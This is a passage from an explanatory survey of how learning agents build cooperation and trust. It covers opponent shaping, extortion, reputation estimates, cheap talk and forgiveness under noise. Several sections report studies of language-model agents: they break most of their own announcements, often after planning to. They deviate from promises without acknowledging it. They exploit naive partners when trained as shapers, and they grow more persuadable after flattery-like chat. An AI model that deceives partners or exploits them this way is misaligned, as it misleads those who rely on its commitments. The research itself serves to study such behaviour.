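One fix is to layer the assumptions, so that A assumes B uses LOLA, then that B assumes the same of A, and so on, but this process does not always converge. Willi and colleagues instead trained neural networks to produce a pair of consistent learning steps, meaning that each agent's step is right given the step its partner will actually take. The method worked with a wider range of step sizes than LOLA. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it came close to the highest possible total payoff, though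 it did not find tit-for-tat.

LOLA also tends to drift away from stable outcomes of the underlying game, and researchers had suspected that the false assumption was the cause. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent updates can drift away too, so correcting what the agents believe about each other doesn't always prevent the drift.

Other methods do not need a model of how B learns. The shaping agent plays a long series of games with B, and B updates its policy between games. The shaping agent's reward is its total over the whole series, so it can use ordinary reinforcement learning to find which early actions lead B to learn behavior that benefits the shaping agent. These methods require much longer training and fixed roles, in which B learns quickly and the shaping agent learns slowly.

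Advantage alignment takes a shorter route. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than what that agent usually gets. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give the formula, which for two agents replaces A's advantage in an ordinary policy-gradient update by

A's advantage now + βγ × (discounted sum of A's past advantages) × (B's advantage now),

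where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. If the past has gone better than usual for A, the update favours actions that are good for B. If it has gone worse, the update favours actions that are bad for B.

For example, suppose the discounted sum of A's past advantages is 0.9 because B has been delivering more than usual. Delivering now lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by 2, so the formula favours delivering if 1.8βγ is more than 1. If the sum is −0.9, the formula favours cheating even more strongly than A's own payoff does. A no longer has to differentiate through B's learning, which makes the method usable with large networks and more than two agents. The method still needs an estimate of how well B is doing, and reciprocity is built into the update instead of discovered by the agents.

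### Extortion as a route to cooperation

An agent built to influence its partner for its own benefit can still end up cooperating. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, offer a three-step explanation that begins with extortion.

A learning-aware agent, one that takes its partner's learning into account, does best against a naive learner by extorting it. If A returns 80% of B's deliveries, as in the earlier example, B's gradient points towards delivering every time. A then gets 2.2 per round, so it has no reason to switch to mutual cooperation, which would give it 2.

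If both agents extort and their strategies are fixed, cooperation declines to zero. But if both continue to learn, each gains by delivering more often, because its partner returns 80% of its deliveries. Both policies therefore become more generous, and the attempts at extortion push the pair towards cooperation.

Two learning-aware agents that only ever play each other may settle into mutual defection before either learns to influence its partner. If the population also includes naive learners, the agents are rewarded for extorting them, which moves the agents away from defection. When agents that have learned to extort play each other, their extortion turns into cooperation.

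Meulemans and colleagues trained agents in a group that also included naive learners, without telling the agents which kind of partner they were facing. The agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other, so they must have worked out which kind of partner they had from how it played.

### Inferring the partner from its conduct

Weis and colleagues removed the separate naive learners. Their agents were small recurrent networks that played 100-round games with the payoffs of the donation game (b = 2, c = 1). Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against memory-one strategies whose five probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1. The agents received no labels, so they had to infer which kind of opponent they faced from the moves so far.

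Learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both training methods tested, on average over ten runs with different random starts. The first was a standard policy-gradient method. In the second, the network learned to predict how games unfold, simulated 15 rounds ahead and made the more promising actions more likely.

The random strategies seem to play the same role as the naive learners in the work of Meulemans and colleagues. An agent that meets many different strategies has to adapt to its partner within a game, and an agent that adapts can be extorted. Weis and colleagues tested each step separately. They froze an agent that had trained only against the random strategies and could find the best reply to each, then trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by making cooperation its best reply while cooperating less itself. Finally, they trained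 two extorters against each other.

The extorters that simulated ahead moved to cooperation. Those trained by the standard method moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random start. Mutual extortion may therefore not be enough to sustain cooperation when training is unstable, although agents trained by the standard method did reach cooperation in the mixed pool.

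Each agent in this setup can be extorted because it adapts quickly within a game, and it can also learn to extort others as its weights slowly change.

Cooperation broke down when the researchers removed either ingredient. Without the random strategies, the learning agents defected against each other, as the explanation predicts. An agent that meets only one kind of partner gains little by learning to tell partners apart, and if it doesn't adapt during a game, its partner cannot influence how it plays that game.

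The agents also ended up defecting against each other when they were told at the start of each game whom they were facing, so the extra information left them worse off. This is probably because an agent that knows it is facing another learner can keep a separate policy for that case, and nothing forces that policy to respond to what the partner does. The partner then gains nothing by cooperating, and the two are in the same position as naive learners.

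An agent that is not told what kind of partner it has must judge the partner by its moves. A partner that returns cooperation may be following a strategy that rewards cooperation, so the agent has reason to cooperate with it. This gives other learners a reason to return cooperation too, since doing so can lead the agent to cooperate with them.

However, this test changed two things at once, giving the agents both all five probabilities of each random strategy and a sign that marked other learners. A sign alone might have done less damage. The games also had a fixed length of 100 rounds, so an agent able to count them would have reason to defect near the end. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for networks of this size to behave as if the game had no end, but more capable agents might not.

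### Shaping between language models

The same kind of influence works on language models, and it does not necessarily lead to cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters, to play repeated games by answering with a single letter. When both were naive learners, they ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, each earning a payoff of 1 per round.

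The researchers then made one copy a shaper. It played five consecutive 20-round games, saw a running count of past outcomes, and updated its weights only after the fifth game, while its partner updated after every game. The shaper ended with a payoff of 3.96 per round and its partner with 0.10.

Ordinary extortion cannot explain such a lopsided result, because it leaves the partner better off cooperating than defecting. Here the partner would have done better by defecting in every round, but it did not learn to. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. Partners that started with a low rate of cooperation ended up nearly as badly off. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not produce the effect, so the longer training horizon seems to matter.

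Garcia Segura and colleagues also found cases in which shaping helped both agents. In the stag hunt, 90% of the pairs without a shaper settled on hunting hare. With a shaper, all pairs hunted stag, and each agent's average payoff rose from 1.30 to 3.96. The shaper gave up nothing, since both agents prefer that outcome.

They also obtained mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but only after changing the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff. The partner kept its ordinary payoffs and still learned to cooperate. An agent that benefits most from mutual cooperation can therefore teach a selfish partner to cooperate. However, the 3.96 that the shaper earned by exploitation suggests that a selfish shaper would not do the same.

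A language model can be shaped in this way only if it keeps training on its own interactions. A model with fixed weights can still adapt within a conversation, but these experiments did not test whether that makes it exploitable.

### Learning the update rule itself

People designed all the update rules above. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce one. After each match, the network takes as input what the agent saw and earned, along with the agent's own payoff table, and outputs a change to the probability of each action in each situation. During training, the researchers rewarded the network for the agent's average payoff over 100 matches. Once trained, the rule doesn't need access to the partner's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

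In the prisoner's dilemma, agents using the rule learned to exploit naive learners. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and its partner in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the exploiting agent's final policy fixed from the beginning, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. It had originally learned to cooperate because its partner's policy kept changing, even though cooperation need not have been worthwhile against any one of those policies.

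Two agents using the rule cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds overall and in 99.8% by the end. The training reward weakens this as evidence that selfish agents cooperate. Copies of the agent made up 40% of its training partners, and in those matches the researchers credited both agents with the average of their two payoffs, which made mutual cooperation the best outcome for each. The researchers chose a selfish objective only for matches with other partners.

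The rule came first in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against other shaping methods, even though it earned less than its partner in six of eight pairings. The tournament ranked methods by total payoff, which helped the rule as it had helped tit-for-tat in Axelrod's tournaments. The rule did less well in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way and both suffer if neither does. Agents using the rule and agents trained only to exploit naive learners both refused to give way, so both usually suffered when they played each other.

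### Beyond small matrix games

In all these games an agent can cooperate by choosing one of two labelled actions. The Coin Game is slightly more complex. Two agents, each with its own colour, move around a grid and get 1 point for any coin they pick up, but an agent loses 2 points whenever a coin of its own colour is taken by the other. To cooperate, an agent has to learn to leave the other's coins alone over a series of moves.

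Foerster and colleagues found that naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. When the agents had to estimate each other's policies from observed moves, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected if they ignored colour. In the same game, Lee and colleagues' learned rule did no shaping. It came to behave like a standard policy-gradient learner and finished third of five, possibly because the version they used there could only shrink or reverse ordinary learning steps.

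Duque and colleagues applied advantage alignment to a simulation in which companies and investors decide over 100 years how much to spend on limiting climate change. Their agents achieved greater total wealth than agents trained with a standard method, while spending less on mitigation. But the original simulation was hardly a social dilemma, since even investors with extreme green incentives barely changed the outcome. The researchers had to make mitigation 70 times as responsive to spending before individual and collective interests clearly diverged. The experiment shows that the method can run in a complicated environment, but it provides little evidence about real climate policy.

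Such results may also be hard for others to reproduce. Lee and colleagues checked each existing method against its published results before admitting it to their tournaments, and advantage alignment did not pass. This may reflect difficulties in setting it up more than a flaw in the method, but it is still a reason to be cautious about a technique whose main attraction is that it scales.

The failure of naive learners to cooperate is the result that has generalized best so far. It occurs with exact and sampled gradients, in the Coin Game and in a language model, and it follows from what a naive gradient leaves out. Successful cooperation depends more on the details of training. The approach of Weis and colleagues assumes the least, since it needs only ordinary reinforcement learning and varied partners, and developers already train large models on varied data. In a richer environment, though,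 an agent would first have to work out which of its partner's actions count as cooperation, and a partner could cooperate in the actions the agent sees while cheating in others.

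## How records, signals and promises build trust

An agent that has to judge its partner by the partner's moves can treat trust as an estimate and revise it after every round. In the investment game described earlier, for example, investing is the better choice if the probability that the partner shares the returns is above one half. The investor needs to estimate that probability, and the partner's record is the obvious evidence to use.

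### Counting past moves

Suppose B cooperates with some fixed probability that A doesn't know, and A starts out considering every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. After r cooperations and s defections, A should estimate the probability of cooperation at

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

Eight cooperations and two defections give an estimate of 9/12 = 0.75, a little below the 80% that A observed, because the starting assumption counts as one extra cooperation and one extra defection. With no record, the estimate is 0.5. Researchers call this the Beta rule, after the beta distribution, the curve that describes A's remaining uncertainty. After ten rounds, the standard deviation is still large, at 0.12. Eighty cooperations and twenty defections would give an estimate of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.04.

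Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, built a rating method for online trade on this rule. It can give partial credit for a deal that went only partly well, and more weight to larger deals. The weighting matters because honesty in small deals is weak evidence about large ones. Jøsang and Ismail cite the case of three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other.

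The rule also assumes that B's probability of cooperating never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. A common remedy is to discount old evidence by multiplying both counts by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1 before adding each new observation. With λ = 0.9, eight cooperations followed by two defections give an estimate of 0.66, while two defections followed by eight cooperations give 0.79. Without discounting, both orders give 0.75.

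Discounting makes the estimate quicker to react but also less certain. With λ = 0.9, the two counts never add up to more than 10, so A's estimate cannot exceed 11/12 (about 0.92), even after a thousand cooperations. One defection then lowers it to 0.83, whereas it would barely move an undiscounted estimate. A defection also loses half its weight in about seven rounds. The best λ therefore depends on how often partners change. Storj Labs (2022) wrote a discounted version of the rule into software that scores the computers in its file-storage network.

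### Inferring what type of partner it is

An agent that knows something about the population of partners can do better than a uniform prior. Suppose A cooperates and knows that B is one of two types. A reciprocator cooperates with probability 0.95, because it occasionally makes a mistake, and an opportunist cooperates with probability 0.5. A quarter of partners are reciprocators, so the odds that B is one are 1 to 3.

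Each observation multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if B is a reciprocator divided by its probability if B is an opportunist. The ratio is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for a cooperation and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for a defection.

| What A has seen | Probability that B is a reciprocator | Probability that B cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 0.61 |
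| One cooperation | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Two cooperations | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Three cooperations | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Three cooperations and a defection | 0.19 | 0.58 |

One defection more than cancels three cooperations, and B would need to cooperate four more times to make up for it. This follows from the likelihoods alone, without any resentment. Reciprocators almost never defect, so a defection is strong evidence that B isn't one. Each cooperation shifts the estimate less because both types cooperate often.

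With other types, the asymmetry can reverse, making a cooperation stronger evidence than a defection. If B cooperates either half the time or 5% of the time, a single cooperation multiplies the odds of the better type by 10, while a defection roughly halves them. Frequent mistakes weaken the original asymmetry. If reciprocators cooperated with probability 0.8, two cooperations would offset a defection.

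A's beliefs about B can change a lot without changing what A does. After the defection, A is fairly sure that B is an opportunist, but it still expects B to cooperate with probability 0.58, which is high enough to make investing worthwhile in the investment game.

### Imitating a committed partner

So far, each type has acted in a fixed way. But an opportunist that understands how A forms its beliefs may act like a reciprocator for as long as that benefits it. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) uses this idea to explain why rational players might cooperate even when both know which round is last.

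Suppose A and B will trade exactly 100 times, and A thinks there is a 5% chance that B is committed to grim trigger. Otherwise B is an opportunist that does whatever benefits it most.

- If A cheats at once, it gets at most 3 now and 1 in each of the other 99 rounds, or 102 in total. A committed B never delivers again, and an opportunist has no reason to.
- If A delivers until B cheats, it gets 200 from a committed B. From an opportunist it gets at least 99, even if B cheats in the first round. The average is at least 0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 99 = 104.05.

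Delivering is therefore better for A, even though A is 95% sure that B is an opportunist. By the same comparison, with n rounds left, delivering is better if the chance of a committed partner is above 3/(n + 1). A 5% chance is enough when at least 60 rounds remain. Cooperation can last longer than this, since the calculation assumes that an opportunist cheats immediately.

An opportunist usually won't cheat early. Whenever B first cheats, it gets 3 in that round and 1 in every later round. Each round it waits, it gets a 2 in place of one of those 1s, provided A still delivers in the next round. B therefore imitates the committed type until the end is near. Until then both types deliver, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and A's belief stays at 5%. This means that a long spotless record can be no evidence of commitment.

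Opportunists stop imitating committed agents in the last rounds. In the final round, A and an opportunistic B both cheat. In the round before, delivering lowers A's payoff by 1 but raises its final-round payoff by 2 if B is committed, because a committed B will deliver again while A cheats. A therefore delivers only if it is at least 50% sure that B is committed. Its belief can rise from 5% to 50% only if 18 in 19 opportunists would have cheated by then. A longer game adds rounds of cooperation at the beginning without adding rounds of cheating at the end.

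In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), Andreoni and Miller tested this account in the laboratory. They varied whether participants could build a reputation and how likely participants thought their opponent was to be altruistic or irrational. The participants' responses strongly supported the account.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1989 that imitation need not end when the game has no last round. Suppose a partner in the investment game faces a new investor every round. Each investor starts with a 1% belief that the partner is committed to sharing, then updates it after seeing all of the partner's earlier choices. An investor that holds back must think sharing is at most 50% likely, so if the partner shares anyway, the next investor's belief that it is committed at least doubles. Six doublings raise the belief from 1% to 64%, so at most six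 investors hold back. A sufficiently patient partner can therefore earn almost as much as if it had publicly committed to sharing from the start.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A partner can also try to build trust by talking. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't lower the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. Like any other evidence, the message should change A's estimate only if one type is more likely to send it than the other. A trader's promise to deliver shouldn't change the estimate, because a trader that plans to cheat would make the same promise.

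Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides' interests agree, as with the hunters' promise to go for the stag, but preferring the same outcome isn't enough. Suppose a hunter that catches hare gets 3.5 instead of 3 when its companion goes for the stag, because it has the hares to itself. Both hunters still do best by catching the stag together, which is worth 4 to each. But a hunter that has already decided on hare now gains if its promise to go for the stag persuades its companion to do so, and the promise is therefore no longer good evidence of what it will do.

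An agent can also learn from what another agent says when it can check the claim. B might claim that it delivered in 98 of its last 100 trades and let A look at the log. If B could easily show the log but doesn't, A can infer that the record is probably poor, since an agent with a good record would have shown it. In a repeated game, A can also check B's promises by comparing them with what B then does. Breaking a promise makes B's later promises less credible, which gives B a reason to keep it.

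A costly signal builds trust by requiring a sacrifice larger than a dishonest sender could gain from it. In the trading game with δ = 0.8, the expected totals are 5 for an agent that nobody trusts, 10 for one that gains a grim-trigger partner's trust and keeps delivering, and 7 for one that gains its trust and cheats at once. Trust is therefore worth 5 to an honest agent and 2 to a cheat. If B requires newcomers to give up 3 before trading, only agents that intend to keep delivering will accept. The sacrifice must be between 2 and 5, because a smaller one would not deter cheats and a larger one would also deter honest agents. This method can be wasteful, because the honest agent gives up more than half of its gain and nobody else may benefit.

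### Cooperating without looking at the price

People tend to trust a friend who agrees to help straight away more than one who first asks how long it will take. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain this with a two-player model in which cooperating sometimes requires a small sacrifice from the first player and sometimes a large one. In each round, an envelope contains the size of the sacrifice. The first player decides whether to open it and then whether to cooperate. The second player sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship.

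Suppose B gives A a benefit of 2 every day. Helping B in return costs A 1 on nine days out of ten and 8 on the tenth. The average cost is 1.7, so the relationship is worth 0.3 per day to A. With δ = 0.9, A can expect nine more days, worth 2.7 in total.

If A looks and sees a cost of 8, it does better to refuse, since it saves 8 and loses only 2.7. If it doesn't look, it does better to help, since refusing saves 1.7 on average and still loses 2.7. An agent that looks will help 90% of the time but refuse B whenever the cost is 8.

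Whether B should care depends on how much those failures hurt it. If B gains 1 when A helps and loses 20 when A refuses on an expensive day, B loses an average of 1.1 per day by dealing with an agent that looks. B should therefore leave any partner that looks, even one that has helped every time so far. If A knows B will leave, A does better not to look, because looking would save it at most 1.7 today but end a relationship worth 2.7. Players don't have to work this out, since Hoffman and colleagues found that evolutionary dynamics can also lead to cooperation without looking.

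Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, obtained a similar result for a single encounter in which the second player can walk away after seeing whether the first one looked. In both versions, the signal works only if the partner can see whether the agent looked. An agent that can look in secret could gain the partner's trust and still refuse when cooperating requires a large sacrifice.

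An agent that helps without looking is easier to rely on, but also easier to exploit. Suppose B can choose when to ask for help and makes one request in five demanding instead of one in ten. A then gives up an average of 2.4, more than the 2 it receives, and may take a while to notice. Even an agent that reliably retaliates can be exploited if its partner thinks the relationship is about to end. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment in which people played against programs that followed grim trigger, some participants cooperated and then defected, perhaps because they expected the game to end soon.

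Still, being predictable is less risky for an agent that reciprocates than for one that cooperates whatever its partner does.

### Announcements by language-model agents

Language-model agents often tell each other what they plan to do, and *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they keep their word when nothing binds them to it. In each round, five agents privately wrote down what they intended to do and what they would announce. They then made their announcements in turn and chose their actions in private. After seeing what everyone had done, they rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and these ratings appeared in the next round's instructions.

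The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six ten-round games, and repeated each setting 20 times. The table gives the share of announcements that were broken when all five agents used the same model.

| Game | Source of conflict | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | All split the bill, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish | 97% | 27% | 98% |
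| El Farol bar | Going out is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the commons | The lake collapses if the total catch is too large | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Someone must volunteer, but each prefers that another does | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | Contributions grow by half, but everyone shares them equally | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link | Rewards depend on the lowest effort in the group | 15% | 0% | 25% |

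Agents broke an average of 49% of their announcements across the 18 combinations. No model was consistently honest or consistently dishonest. Agents broke the fewest announcements in the weakest-link game, a coordination problem like the stag hunt. This fits the theory that cheap talk works best when the players' interests align.

Shi and colleagues call a broken announcement premeditated if the agent's private plan already differed from it, and impulsive if the agent announced its actual plan but then did something else. About 79% of all breaks were premeditated. The share was nearly 100% for GPT and Llama in the diner's dilemma, but under 5% for GPT in the volunteer's dilemma. For GPT in the El Farol game, the share is more than 96% in the paper's abstract but about a third in its detailed results.

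"Premeditated" may be too strong a word, because a plan is text that the model generates and may not reflect what determines its action. The instructions also had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. They did not include the number of rounds that would follow, so the agents had little basis for judging the value of a reputation for honesty.

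In a companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned announcements to nine models and then let the models act once. The models deviated from the announcements in 56.6% of cases, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Because the models hadn't chosen these promises, this is weaker evidence of dishonesty than breaking an announcement of their own would be.

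An agent can also break an announcement without cheating its partner. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents mostly announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. This gave them almost the full cooperative payoff of 3 each, while GPT agents ordered the expensive dish and got 2. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and few after that, but their payoff stayed at 2 because they kept defecting and now announced it.

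In the public goods game, GPT and Claude agents both became more honest. By the last round, GPT agents earned about what they would have by contributing nothing, while Claude agents contributed about 2 of their 5 tokens on average.

When one Llama agent joined four agents of another model in the diner's dilemma, it earned much less than they did. It averaged 0.82 against 2.37 for each GPT agent, and 0.02 against 2.62 for each Claude agent. Letting it announce last, after hearing the others, widened the gaps. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as non-binding.

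Their own figures give this explanation only limited support. The Llama agent's orders matched the Claude agents' announcements 55% of the time, while the Claude agents' orders matched the Llama agent's announcements 80% of the time. Two Llama agents in a group with three GPT agents also earned more than the GPT agents. Llama may simply order the cheap dish more often, as it did among copies of itself. In any case, a model's behaviour among its own copies did not reliably predict how well it would do in a mixed group.

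### Asking models how much they trust each other

The trust ratings in these experiments tracked how accurately agents announced their moves more than how often they cooperated. Llama agents in the diner's dilemma cooperated almost every time but gave each other an average rating of 1.07 out of 5. Claude agents defected and gave each other 2.58. This is partly because the scale defined 5 as reliably following through. An agent that uses such a rating to decide whether to cooperate could easily avoid the more cooperative partner.

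Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, compared what models report about trust with what they do. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, all much older than today's leading models, and always paired a model with a copy of itself. To build trust, they let the two copies chat, inserted a friendly conversation that they had written themselves, or told one copy that it had a long-standing relationship with the other. They then measured trust in three ways:

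- a questionnaire of 18 questions that psychologists developed for couples,
- investment games with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000,
- whether the model changed its answer to a contentious question when the other copy argued against it.

Across roughly two dozen variants of the methods for building trust, the correlations between the different kinds of trust measure ranged from weak to strongly negative. After friendly conversation, GPT-4o reported much more faith in its partner but hardly changed how much it invested. DeepSeek's questionnaire answers barely changed, yet it invested less when the stakes were high. All the methods made the models easier to persuade, even though the researchers used exactly the same arguments each time.

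These correlations compare ways of building trust, so they don't show that a particular agent reporting high trust will invest less. Investment also had limited room to rise, since GPT-4o already invested about 79% of small budgets before any attempt to build trust. Being open to persuasion isn't quite the same as relying on a partner to cooperate. But the persuasion results point to a practical risk, because a few friendly messages made the models more likely to change their answers, even though the messages gave no evidence that the partner was reliable. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the high questionnaire scores come mainly from sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell others what they want to hear.

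## How violations erode trust and how cooperation recovers

Even an agent that always means to cooperate will sometimes fail to, or appear to fail. A server can crash before delivering, or a partner can misread its log and conclude that nothing arrived. The pair's response determines whether such an accident disrupts one round or ends the relationship.

### One error between two reciprocators

Suppose A and B have always delivered in their daily trade, and in round 2 A's delivery fails by accident. The table shows what happens next when both follow tit-for-tat and when both follow win-stay lose-shift. A's action comes first, and the failed delivery counts as a defection.

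| Round | Both use tit-for-tat | Both use win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (A's error) | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

If both play tit-for-tat, then in round 3 B punishes A's failure, while A copies B's delivery from round 2. In round 4, A punishes B for that punishment. They keep taking turns punishing each other, and each averages 1.5 per round instead of 2, although neither intended to cheat.

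A second error ends the alternation. If the agent whose turn it is to defect delivers by mistake, both go back to delivering. If the other agent's delivery fails, both defect until another error occurs.

Over a long relationship, cooperation falls to one half. Let y be the share of rounds in which each agent delivers, and let each action go wrong with probability ε. A tit-for-tat agent means to deliver whenever its partner has just delivered, so

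y = (1 − ε)y + ε(1 − y),

which gives y = 1/2 for any ε above zero. Copying favours neither action, while errors turn deliveries into defections and defections into deliveries at the same rate. The two therefore balance only when they are equally common.

Making errors rarer only delays the decline in cooperation. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low error rates. However, this result applies to very long relationships. If one action in a thousand goes wrong, the first error occurs after about 500 rounds on average, and about nine in ten 50-round relationships have no errors.

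### Strategies that recover, and how much they can forgive

Win-stay lose-shift returns to cooperation two rounds after the error. A receives 3 in round 2, so it defects again, and B receives 0, so it switches to defecting. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperating. If 1% of actions go wrong, two such agents cooperate about 97% of the time. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) found that the strategy did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations with many competing strategies.

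Generous tit-for-tat restores cooperation by chance. B overlooks A's error with probability q, in which case both deliver in round 3. Otherwise B defects once, and A overlooks that defection with the same probability. With q = 1/2, an error leads to one retaliation on average, and agents with a 1% error rate cooperate about 98% of the time.

A higher q ends the retaliation sooner but makes cheating cheaper. The strategy has to deter two kinds of cheat:

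- A partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R, and in the next round loses R − S with probability 1 − q. This doesn't pay if q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).
- A partner that always defects averages qT + (1 − q)P. This is no more than R if q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

In a relationship with no foreseeable end, the largest safe rate of forgiveness is therefore

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

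With the trading payoffs, both terms are 1/2, so an agent should forgive at most half of defections. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so the limit is a third. Frequent errors also lower the limit, because a partner then has less control over how the agent treats it. If one action in eight goes wrong, the limit in the trade drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

Win-stay lose-shift has no such rate to adjust, and with the trading payoffs, a partner that always defects against it earns exactly as much as one that cooperates. The strategy responds to constant defection by alternating between delivering and defecting, so the partner gets 3 and 1 in turn. The average is 2, the same as for mutual cooperation. If the temptation payoff were above 3, constant defection would earn more than cooperating.

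The strategy's one advantage over the generous one is that it keeps exploiting a partner that never retaliates. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) recommends being a little greedy in this way when the environment is noisy. A population of tit-for-tat players can drift into cooperating unconditionally, since nothing penalises the change, and defectors can easily exploit unconditional cooperators.

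The quick recovery also depends on both agents moving at once. If A and B take turns delivering, they can't switch together. After one error, two win-stay lose-shift agents endlessly repeat two defections followed by one delivery, while two tit-for-tat agents defect on every turn until the next error. In the simulations of *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, pairs using these strategies scored 106.5 and 104.5. Pairs using Forgiver, which answers a defection with one defection and then offers cooperation again, scored 174.8, close to the 190 scored by two unconditional cooperators.

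Any simple strategy can tolerate only so much randomness. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* found that evolved strategies lost efficiency in some games once the minimum level of randomness in their actions reached about 1%.

### When neither side can tell an error from a cheat

An agent that knows it made the error can stop the retaliation by itself. After its failed delivery, A could accept one defection from B and deliver anyway, and if B plays tit-for-tat, it would then go back to delivering. But if B's log wrongly shows that A's delivery never arrived, B will punish what it believes is cheating. A doesn't know it has anything to make up for, so it sees the punishment as an unprovoked attack.

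In a 1984 model of cartels by Edward Green and Robert Porter, firms that have agreed to limit their output see only the market price, which can fall because a rival is cheating or because demand is weak. If the price drops below a set level, all the firms compete for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement.

The same arrangement could work for the two traders. Suppose they see only a shared log, which records a failed swap with probability p if both deliver and with a higher probability r if one cheats. The trading payoffs are now averages, so an agent can't work out from a single round's payoff what happened. After a failed swap, both cheat for L rounds and then start afresh. Neither gains by cheating during normal trade if

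δ + δ² + … + δ^L ≥ 1/(r − 2p).

The left side is the expected number of punishment rounds, allowing for the chance that the relationship ends first. False alarms count twice on the right side because they make a failed swap weaker evidence of cheating and also make honest trade less valuable, so a cheater has less to lose.

With p = 10%, r = 90% and δ = 0.9, it takes two rounds of punishment to deter cheating. Each agent's expected total is then 18.5, compared with 20 without false alarms. If the first failed swap ended cooperation permanently, the total would be 15.3. If false alarms were at least half as common as alarms after real cheating, no punishment would be long enough to deter it.

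In this equilibrium, both agents know every failed swap is an accident, since neither has a reason to cheat. They still have to punish it, because cheating would become worthwhile if they didn't. They also need to see the same log, because with private records one agent could start punishing while the other was still delivering.

Some cheats defect rarely enough that their defections look like accidents. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that an occasional defection could be a ploy to collect the temptation payoff as a bonus. Suppose honest partners fail in 5% of rounds, and an agent breaks off with any partner that fails more than 10 times in 100. The agent wrongly drops an honest partner only about 1% of the time, but a partner that adds three deliberate defections per 100 rounds stays within the limit more than 80% of the time. A stricter limit would exclude more cheats but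 also more honest partners.

Generous tit-for-tat doesn't have to judge whether a defection was deliberate. It forgives every defection with the same probability, q, and as long as q is below the safe limit, each extra defection loses the partner more than it gains. Forgiveness that follows a fixed pattern is easier to exploit. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, ignores isolated errors because it defects only after two defections in a row. But a partner that cheats every other round never provokes retaliation, and averages 2.5 while the forgiving agent averages 1. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) argues that generous tit-for-tat avoids this trade-off between tolerance and exploitability because it forgives at random.

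### How people play when actions go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated donation games in which a computer sometimes reversed the action a player had chosen. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own action, but they saw only their partner's final action, not the intended one. Another round followed with probability 7/8, and the benefit of cooperating was between 1.5 and 4 times the cost.

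The table covers the last four games of each session. Lenient strategies wait for more than one defection before they punish, and forgiving strategies can return to cooperation after punishing. Always cooperating counts as both lenient and forgiving.

| Error rate | Benefit ÷ cost | Cooperation, all rounds | Lenient strategies | Forgiving strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1.5 | 32% | 18% | 31% |
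| 1/8 | 2 | 49% | 62% | 29% |
| 1/8 | 2.5 | 61% | 60% | 44% |
| 1/8 | 4 | 59% | 63% | 57% |
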